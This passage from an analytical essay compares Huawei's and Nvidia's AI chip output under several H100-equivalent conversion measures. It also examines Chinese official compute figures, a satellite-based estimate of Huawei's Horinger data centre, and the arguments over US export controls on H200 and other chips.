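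The FP8 version fits Epoch AI's other numbers better. If all 5.9 million chips are B300s or Rubins, and Rubin's FP8 rate is half its FP4 rate of 35 PFLOPS, then 23 million H100e in FP8 requires about 4.4 million B300s and 1.5 million Rubins. Those chips have the memory bandwidth of about 20 million H100s, which matches the bandwidth gap Epoch AI reports. If the 23 million were a TPP figure, the same calculation would give the bandwidth of only about 16 million H100s.

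The next table uses this reconstructed mix for Nvidia and the announced specifications for Huawei, except where it says otherwise.

| Conversion | Huawei (million H100e) | Nvidia (million H100e) | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit, with the 910C compared at 16 bits | 0.88 | 23 | 3.8% |
| The same, with every 950 in the slowest grade | 0.77 | 23 | 3.4% |
| FP8 only, so the 910C has to use 16 bits | 0.71 | 23 | 3.1% |
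| TPP | 0.88 | 28 | 3.1% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.15 | 20 | 5.7% |
| FP4 on every chip that has it | 1.42 | 56 | 2.5% |

The first row is Epoch AI's own result. Huawei's total varies by a factor of two, from 0.71 to 1.42 million, and the row with the highest total also has the lowest Huawei share. Counting FP4 raises Huawei's total by 61% but more than doubles Nvidia's, so Huawei's output falls by a third relative to Nvidia's.

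A total on its own can therefore easily mislead. At FP4, Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 3% of Nvidia's. But someone who correctly calculated that Huawei will make 1.4 million H100e that year, and compared this with the published 23 million for Nvidia, would conclude that the share is 6%.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's share would reach only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Measuring bandwidth instead, with the same chip counts, gives nearly the same share. Across these measures, Nvidia makes between 18 and 40 times as much as Huawei.

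### The Chinese government's figure

China's government publishes its own total for what it calls intelligent computing power, which roughly means AI chips. The National Data Administration released its latest annual report on 8 June 2026. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), a story about the report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the total at the end of 2025 as 159万PFlops(FP16), which is 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, at 16 bits. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English account of the same report, gives the number but omits the 16-bit format.

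One EFLOPS is a million TFLOPS, so the figure converts as follows:

- at 16 bits: 1,590,000,000 ÷ 989 = 1.61 million H100e
- at 8 bits: 1,590,000,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.80 million H100e

The first result is correct because the official figure is in FP16. To use 8-bit rates, an analyst would first have to double the 1,590 EFLOPS, and the result would again be 1.61 million. The second result is also hard to believe because it is lower than ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese-made chips alone.

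The official figure of 1.61 million is about 11% below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. Their closeness gives some support to both, but they may not count the same chips. Officials may not know about smuggled chips, and without those ChinaTalk's figure is 1.4 million. The government may also count older chips that ChinaTalk leaves out.

Official figures don't always use the same number format. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the previous edition of the report, puts all of China's computing power at 280 EFLOPS in FP32, a 32-bit format. For the same year, 谷 reports an estimate by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur of 725 EFLOPS for AI computing alone. Comparing the two figures without accounting for their formats would imply that China's AI chips had 2.6 times the capacity of all its computers together.

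Officials have given several totals since mid-2025. *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (Henan Provincial Government, 2025) quotes the first, from a deputy industry minister. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English service, reports the total for March 2026. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports the June 2026 total, given by the director of the National Institute of Data Development. The latest total comes from the industry ministry and appears in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026).

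| End of | EFLOPS | Format stated | At 16 bits (million H100e) | At 8 bits (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | none | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | FP16 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | FP16 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | none | 2.43 | 1.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | none | 2.62 | 1.31 |

The jump in the second half of 2025 is suspicious. At 16 bits, China would have added about 810,000 H100e in six months, nearly as much as the 840,000 or so obtained by adding Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output and ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling for all of 2025. The ministry also reports growth of 146% in the year to September 2026, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. Two thirds of the six-month increase would then have come in the last three months of 2025.

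Officials may have started counting chips they had missed before, or changed what they count. Part of the jump could also come from combining figures from different agencies, but those figures seem to differ too little to explain the jump. For June 2026, the institute's figure was about 10% above the ministry's.

The government can directly monitor only part of the official total. 高 (2025) reports in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* that a national platform could monitor 857 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, or 54% of the total. By March 2026, according to CGTN, the platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS, or 73%. IDC and Inspur had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, about a third less than the government later reported. The official figure is therefore useful for checking an estimate's order of magnitude, but probably not for choosing between, say, 1.4 and 1.8 million H100e.

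The Chinese government's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). If this figure is also in FP16, the same conversion gives 9.9 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly ten times that in 2028 alone. Reaching the target from the September 2026 level requires growth of about 37% a year, which is modest by China's recent standards.

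### From a satellite image to 81,000 H100e

Estimates for single data centres don't start from national chip counts, so they offer a partly separate check. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the compute at one of China's largest data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Readers can follow the whole calculation by using it with Epoch AI's page *Huawei Horinger*, which tracks the site building by building.

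| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI buildings | Dense cooling equipment in satellite images | 4 buildings |
| Estimate their power | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 MW |
| Allow for empty racks | Reported occupancy of about 76% in the area | 216 MW |
| Keep the buildings in operation | Moving fans, water vapour, parked cars | 3 buildings, 170 MW |
| Work out which chips they hold | Huawei's sales four months before each building opened | 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs |
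| Convert the chips | About 0.76 H100e for each 910C | 81,000 H100e |

The first step matters because most of the buildings look alike from above. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers and need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded one zone of the campus that has nearly identical three-storey buildings but far fewer cooling towers.

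Epoch AI relied partly on rooftop fans to judge whether a building was running. The fans leave coloured ghost images in satellite pictures only when they are spinning. The first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in late December 2026, which would bring the site to 104,000 H100e.

The estimate uses the Ascend conversion factor only in the last step. The chip count before that depends on how much power each chip needs, about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server. If each chip actually needed 20% more power, the building would hold a sixth fewer chips, and the H100e total would also be a sixth lower.

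The same 113,000 chips would count as about 43,000 H100e if the conversion compared 16-bit performance on the Ascend with FP8 performance on the H100, or about 104,000 if it compared bandwidth. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval, 36,000 to 141,000, is wider than the range between these two figures. For this site, uncertainty about the number of chips matters more than the choice of conversion factor.

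Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They count each of Nvidia's B200s and B300s as about 2.5 H100e. If Colossus 2 contains only those chips, it has about 450,000 of them, and Horinger has a quarter as many chips. Horinger would have nearly 10% of Colossus 2's capacity if the two were compared by memory bandwidth, about 4% if the 910C had to use 16-bit formats while Colossus 2 used FP8, and 2 to 4% if Colossus 2 used FP4.

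The choice of conversion will matter more for Horinger's next building, which Epoch AI expects in early 2028. It should have room for 100,000 units of the 950DT, or about 76,000 at the usual occupancy. By peak 8-bit throughput, these would add about 37,000 H100e. The site's compute would grow by 36% while its power grew by 62%, so Huawei would appear to be building less efficiently than before. By bandwidth, the same chips would add about 91,000 H100e, increasing the site's compute by 68%.

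As a check, Cottier and Bye compare the site with Huawei's sales. They put cumulative sales at 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11% of them by August. That share is plausible for a flagship site, and they found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed it. The sales figure also implies that Huawei sold about 257,000 910Cs in the first quarter of 2026, or 60% of what Epoch AI expects for the whole year. Such a fast start would make sense if Huawei was using up its stockpile of foreign memory.

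### How conversion compares with other sources of error

For Huawei's chips alone, the conversion factor adds more uncertainty than the chip count, unless the US Commerce Department's low estimate covers all Ascend chips. The table converts the differing counts for 2025 using the same peak factors as before.

| Count for 2025 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 565,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 390,000 |
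| Commerce Department, if all were 910Cs | 200,000 | 158,000 |

Bernstein counts fewer 910Cs, so the gap between its total and SemiAnalysis's widens to a factor of 1.4 in H100e. The choice of conversion makes a much larger difference, a factor of 2.6.

ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese-made chips, 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, seems too narrow to cover uncertainty in both the conversion factors and the chip counts. Changing only the Ascend factor, from a comparison of 16-bit with FP8 performance to one based on bandwidth, moves the total from 557,000 to 1.11 million. That spans roughly the whole range before accounting for any error in the counts. ChinaTalk attributes the width of its range mainly to conversion factors, especially Huawei's.

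Most smuggled chips are Nvidia H100s, H200s and B200s, which are easy to convert because their specifications are public, but nobody knows how many there are. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation, which gave a median of 240,000 H100e. It raised this to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The increase is almost as much compute as Horinger contains.

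Epoch AI has since published a somewhat higher estimate of smuggling, though its median is within the ranges of the other two. The estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, so adding it to an estimate of overseas rental wouldn't double-count chips.

Overseas rental is the least certain part of the total. ChinaTalk's simulation starts from known projects, mainly a large cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplies their compute to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates limits of 670,000 and 9 million H100e for rental from American providers alone. The upper limit is the roughly 16 million H100e that these providers own minus what American AI labs rent. It assumes that Chinese companies could be using all the rest, so it reflects missing records more than likely use.

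In ChinaTalk's national total, the range for remote access is 1.2 million H100e wide and the range for smuggling is 1.15 million wide. The choice of Ascend conversion factor accounts for a spread of about 550,000. If better records from cloud providers halved the remote-access range, they would narrow the total by 600,000 H100e, slightly more than complete agreement on the Ascend factor would.

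## What the conversions imply about export controls

Supporters and critics of US export controls both cite comparisons of Huawei's output with Nvidia's when they argue about how far Huawei is behind, whether selling Nvidia chips to China would add much to China's computing power, and whether the controls have worked. The choice of conversion factor barely affects the conclusion that Huawei is far behind, but it can reverse the ranking of the Nvidia chips that China might buy. Conversion factors alone cannot show what caused Huawei's deficit.

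### Current limits on both sides

The United States bars sales of the B300 to China and reviews exports of the older H200 case by case, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). In 2025 President Trump declined to allow the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip that Nvidia had proposed for China. The H20 needs a licence even though its TPP is below the thresholds. IFP notes that Chinese regulators banned its import in 2025.

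American officials have licensed far more H200s than China has let in. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed requests to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and approvals for more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Mark's *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (2026) puts the number of approved H200s at 579,868. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

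Beijing then delayed imports of the chips. About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies have received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

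On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason, and that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the quarter to 25 October.

The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At roughly $25,000 per H200, it would cover about 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Earlier sales probably don't explain the difference, because a US official told Congress in mid-July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The 600,000 is close to the number of licensed H200s, so Reuters' sources may have counted some chips that Nvidia had not yet delivered.

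The United States has also tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. The November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster says that data centres already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters now also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American customers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, more than the 600,000 H200s would add when converted by peak performance, so the rental rule could matter more than the H200 licences.

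### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

McGuire uses TPP to argue for keeping the controls. He calculates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2% in the second. In his median case, the share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. IFP puts China's total output of AI chips at 1 to 2% of American production in 2026. Epoch AI's chip counts put Huawei at 2.5% to 5.7% of Nvidia's output, depending on the conversion.

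No defensible conversion factor would make Huawei's output equal to Nvidia's. For the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's count to equal Nvidia's 23 million H100e, each would have to be worth about 15 H100s. The highest factor for any Ascend, based on arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, is about 1.2, for the 950DT by bandwidth. To reach even a tenth of Nvidia's output, the average Ascend would have to be worth 1.5 H100s. A fuller model of inference could put Huawei's chips above 1.5, but it would also raise Nvidia's total, because a GB300 scores far above an H100 on Li's index.

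Some of McGuire's more striking comparisons depend on TPP. He writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. A hundredfold increase on his high figure of 800,000 chips would be 80 million 950s, with about 40% of the TPP he expects from Nvidia. The same chips would have between half and 1.3 times Nvidia's total memory bandwidth, depending on how many were 950DTs. His claim therefore doesn't hold for bandwidth, but this doesn't weaken his broader conclusion, because nobody expects Huawei to make 80 million chips.

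### Which Nvidia chip would add most?

The answer for individual Nvidia chips depends much more on the measure. The table shows how much a million of each chip would add, as a percentage of Huawei's expected 2026 output. It assumes that the B30A has half the arithmetic performance of a B300 and a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second. The bandwidth figure follows from McGuire's statement that the H200 has 20% more bandwidth than the B30A.

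| One million chips | Peak 8-bit | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 17% | 17% | 104% |
| H200 | 114% | 114% | 125% |
| B30A | 129% | 194% | 104% |

A million H20s would therefore add little for training but would roughly double the bandwidth that Huawei supplies in a year. McGuire stresses that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, but its bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high. Someone mainly worried about China's capacity to serve users should therefore have objected to the H20 almost as strongly as to the H200.

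Whether Trump allowed the stronger chip also depends on the measure. He allowed the H200 and refused the B30A, which has a much higher TPP but lower bandwidth. The B30A's large lead in TPP comes from FP4, which the H200 lacks. In FP8, which both chips support, the B30A is only 14% faster.

IFP compares the chips by performance per dollar. It estimates that an H200 cluster would cost China about 50% more than an American cluster with the same FP8 training performance, and a B30A cluster 20% more. For inference, IFP finds that the H200 nearly matches Blackwell chips on many workloads but is up to five times less cost-effective on others. It rejects Nvidia's marketing claim of a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell, partly because Nvidia compared Blackwell running 4-bit models with the H200 running 8-bit ones and ignored the difference in price.

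IFP's inference estimate may now be too favourable to the H200. Li's index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on long agentic tasks. If a GB300 costs $40,000 and an H100 costs $25,000, that is about 16 times the capacity per dollar. An H200 would do better than an H100 because it has more memory, but probably not by enough to narrow the gap to five times. If so, selling H200s would help China less with AI agents than IFP's figures suggest, and about as much as they suggest with training.

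### How many H200s?

McGuire's main warning is that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would, by his calculation, give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million H200s have a combined TPP of about 47 billion. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's chips would have about 20 billion in 2026 and 32 billion in 2027, so the claim holds comfortably for both years.

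Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei could catch up in 2027 only if at least five sixths of the four million chips in McGuire's high case were 950DTs. Epoch AI estimates that 950DTs make up less than a third of the 950s in 2026, because HBM is scarce. McGuire's date therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of measure.

The figure of three million H200s is an assumption, though. It equals about 9% of Nvidia's computing power for the year, and McGuire considers it reasonable because China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. US officials have licensed less than a fifth as many. The next table shows how Nvidia's lead changes with the number of H200s. It divides Nvidia's 2026 output by Huawei's output plus the H200s, and uses 100,000 as a rough estimate of how many H200s $2.4 billion bought.

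| H200s that reach China | Peak 8-bit | Memory bandwidth | FP4 on every chip that has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 23 | 16 | 37 |
| 600,000 | 16 | 10 | 28 |
| 3 million | 6 | 4 | 13 |

Three million H200s shrink the lead by at least two thirds on every measure, but 100,000 make little difference on any of them. People who disagree about the effect of H200 sales should therefore first agree on how many chips they are discussing.

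IFP's estimate also depends on how many H200s China buys. It calculates that unlimited H200 exports would cut the American advantage in computing power produced in 2026 from 21 times to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in FP8, or from 49 times to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American companies fully used FP4. IFP assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have spent on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies. Beijing has instead limited purchases, so the actual result for 2026 is much closer to the estimate for no exports than to the one for unlimited exports.

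McGuire also warned that large H200 exports would let Chinese companies build some of the world's biggest data centres. Three million chips split among four companies would give each 750,000, nearly three times the equivalent of 275,000 H200s in Colossus, then the largest site. Colossus 2 has since surpassed it, with more than a million H100e. 750,000 H200s would equal about two thirds of Colossus 2 when measured by 8-bit arithmetic, and would match it when measured by bandwidth.

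### Would the chips add to Chinese supply or replace it?

These comparisons matter little if each imported chip leads China to make one fewer of its own. IFP argues that this wouldn't happen, because Chinese factories can't meet demand and Beijing would keep supporting them anyway. In its view, companies would buy everything Huawei could make and use H200s as well. IFP cites SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

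Prices on China's unofficial market support IFP's view of demand. In late October, sellers offered servers with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile. That is roughly $115,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could get enough Ascends that did the same work. The price also reflects Beijing's import limits, so it doesn't measure the effect of American controls alone.

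IFP was less successful at predicting China's behaviour. In December 2025 it noted that Beijing had not restricted the H200, and it expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing kept holding back imports after Washington approved the much better H200, which counts against McGuire's reading, although Beijing may still be hoping for Blackwell.

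Beijing's reported plan to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference fits the chips' specifications. An H200 does twice as much FP8 arithmetic as a 950DT but has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. A Chinese company therefore gives up less by using Huawei's chip for decode than for training.

Some Chinese demand has moved to the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that complies with the US rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each. A chip that needs no licence must have a TPP below 4,800, or 0.30 H100e, so three million could total up to 0.9 million H100e, about as much as Huawei's whole output for 2026. But Nvidia reportedly told partners to expect 5 to 10% of their orders, which would be at most 90,000 H100e. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive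 $70 billion GPU order*, put the share at 1%. The cards could equal more H100s when measured by memory bandwidth, which the thresholds don't limit.

### The case for using more and weaker chips

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued against the controls in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes his reasons: China makes 60% or more of the world's "mainstream chips", and because "AI is a parallel computing problem", it could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many.

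Zvi summarizes the rest of the argument in a critical commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. In this argument, China can make do with less efficient chips because it has abundant energy and empty, powered data centres. The argument adds that the United States is so far ahead that a few sales won't matter, and that refusing to sell means giving up the world's second-largest market. Huang called conceding that market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

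ChinaTalk replied that there are different kinds of computing power and that a single national total is an incomplete measure. This objection is strongest against the 60% figure, because most mainstream chips control cars, appliances and other machines and would convert to almost no H100e. A country could therefore make most of the world's chips by count and still have very little capacity for AI.

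Huang's point about parallel computing is right, within limits. All the conversions in use rest on the assumption that enough weak chips can do the work of a strong one, and Huawei's large systems show that they can in practice, with some losses. Weaker chips aren't necessarily worse value either. Blablová and Rahman found that the 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of the price. IFP puts the H200 only 16% ahead of the 910C in processing power per dollar, and 32% ahead in bandwidth.

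China's difficulty is making enough chips. Matching the 8-bit computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 29 million 910Cs. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 44 gigawatts, and cheap energy would make them less expensive to run. But at SMIC's early 2025 yield of six finished chips per wafer, making them in a year would take about 400,000 wafers a month, 20 times CSIS's estimate of SMIC's whole output at that level of technology. Even if every die worked and only packaging caused losses, SMIC would need about 80,000 wafers a month.

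Huang, however, claimed only that China could build frontier models with far less computing power than the United States has, if it concentrated enough in one place. That doesn't require matching Nvidia. The chips inside China come to between 1.4 and 3.6 million H100e, depending on the measure, which is at least five times what Colossus had in late 2025. Much of this computing power is scattered or already serving users, and McGuire notes that the amount behind the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Still, comparing the two countries' output can't show that China has too little to build frontier models.

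Huang argued that Nvidia's sales would hardly affect China's computing power, but also that they would decide whether Chinese developers kept using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Zvi objects that these claims conflict. Both could be true if Nvidia sold enough chips to keep developers interested but too few to matter for national capacity. That is plausible at 100,000 H200s, but 600,000 would equal about two thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

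### Systems instead of chips

A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's reply makes a better case for Huawei than Huang's figures do. The commenter argues that competition is moving from single chips to whole systems, and that Huawei is redesigning how chips connect instead of just adding more weak ones. The main example is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which has 8,192 chips, 8 million TFLOPS of FP8 compute and 1,152 terabytes of memory. It equals about 22 of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks in FP8 compute, 15 in FP4 compute and 57 in memory bandwidth.

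Better connections between chips make each Ascend more useful, especially for large models, but Huawei builds its linked systems from the same limited supply of chips. McGuire calculates that even in his high case, Huawei could make only about 600 SuperPoDs and fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. If all those racks were GB300s, Huawei's systems would have about 7% of the racks' 8-bit arithmetic capacity and 15% of their bandwidth. Both percentages overstate Huawei's share, because many of the racks will contain faster Rubin chips.

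According to another comment, Chinese developers design their models around slow memory, so a conversion based on other models undervalues their chips. DeepSeek's live results give this some support, since its 950DTs earned about twice as much per unit of peak arithmetic as the competing Nvidia chips. Even doubling the value of every Ascend made in 2026 would leave Huawei's output at less than 8% of Nvidia's.

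### The headline numbers under other measures

Huang also said that the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, according to StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*. He didn't specify a measure, and none of the usual ones gives a ratio close to 100. The United States has about seven times as much as China, according to Epoch AI's estimates of where AI chips end up. McGuire's and IFP's numbers are more reliable, but several of them also change a lot depending on the measure.

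| Claim | Measure used | Under another measure |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire: Huawei makes about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, in his high case | TPP | 7–10% by memory bandwidth |
| McGuire: Nvidia's best chips will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027 | TPP | 5.5–8 times by memory bandwidth |
| McGuire: three million H200s exceed Chinese output until 2028 or 2029 | TPP | 2027 at the earliest, by memory bandwidth |
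| IFP: unlimited H200 exports leave the US 1.3–4.0 times ahead | FP8 | 2.1–6.7 times in FP4 |
| IFP: an H200 has 32% more processing power than a 910C | 8-bit | 50% more by bandwidth; up to 2.5 times as much where the 910C has to train in 16 bits |
| Huang: the US has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else | None given | About 7 times China's by peak operations |
| ChinaTalk commenter: CloudMatrix 384 delivers 300 PFLOPS | 16-bit | 1.7 times a GB300 rack at 16 bits; 0.6 times if the rack uses FP4 |

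McGuire's choice of TPP generally makes Huawei look weaker than a bandwidth comparison would. He is mainly concerned with training, where arithmetic matters more, so the choice doesn't show bias. IFP's preference for FP8 makes the American lead look smaller than FP4 would, which weakens IFP's own case. But it also makes H200 exports look more damaging, because an H200's performance is much closer to a B300's in FP8 than in FP4.

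### Did the controls cause the gap?

McGuire concludes that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls are working. A low Nvidia-equivalent figure can't establish that alone, because Huawei might have been behind anyway. Establishing it would also require an estimate of how many chips Huawei would have made, and how good they would have been, if it had kept its access to foreign suppliers.

Huawei's best chips were about level with Nvidia's in 16-bit speed before the United States cut the company off from TSMC, and they have fallen behind since. By Huawei's rating, its best first-generation 910, which TSMC made, was slightly faster than Nvidia's A100. After the cutoff, the best 910B reached only 0.40 of an H100, and the 950DT now reaches 0.22 of a B300. Nvidia's faster progress could explain some of the change, but McGuire points out that SMIC is still stuck at roughly the level of technology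 used to make the A100, and attributes this to controls on chipmaking equipment.

Where Huawei got its components is stronger evidence. Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025 depended heavily on TSMC dies that it obtained in breach of the controls, and on foreign HBM that it stockpiled before the United States restricted it. If Chinese factories could have supplied both in volume, Huawei would have had little reason to breach the controls or build a stockpile. This argument doesn't depend on how Ascend chips convert into Nvidia chips.

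The argument is also about controls on manufacturing, which people often confuse with limits on Nvidia's sales. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* distinguishes how many chips China can make from how many it can buy, and argues that Washington has focused on purchases while doing almost nothing new about chipmaking tools. It adds that Chinese companies couldn't make even the small number of chips they make today without foreign tools. A comment reply on ChinaTalk's other article says most estimates put China about ten years away from building its own version of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers.

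Limits on Nvidia's sales can't reduce Huawei's output directly, and they may increase it by leaving Huawei with more customers. Huang has said that US restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Huawei's output grew quickly over the same period, which is consistent with the controls speeding its growth. But Chinese demand for AI also surged, and Beijing blocked Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell.

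Beijing's import limits support IFP's view that China would protect Huawei whatever Washington did. They have also prevented the most useful test of IFP's and Huang's arguments. If 600,000 H200s had reached Chinese data centres and Huawei had still sold every chip it could make, the imports would clearly have added to China's supply. If Huawei's orders had fallen, Huang would have had good evidence that American sales slow Huawei down.
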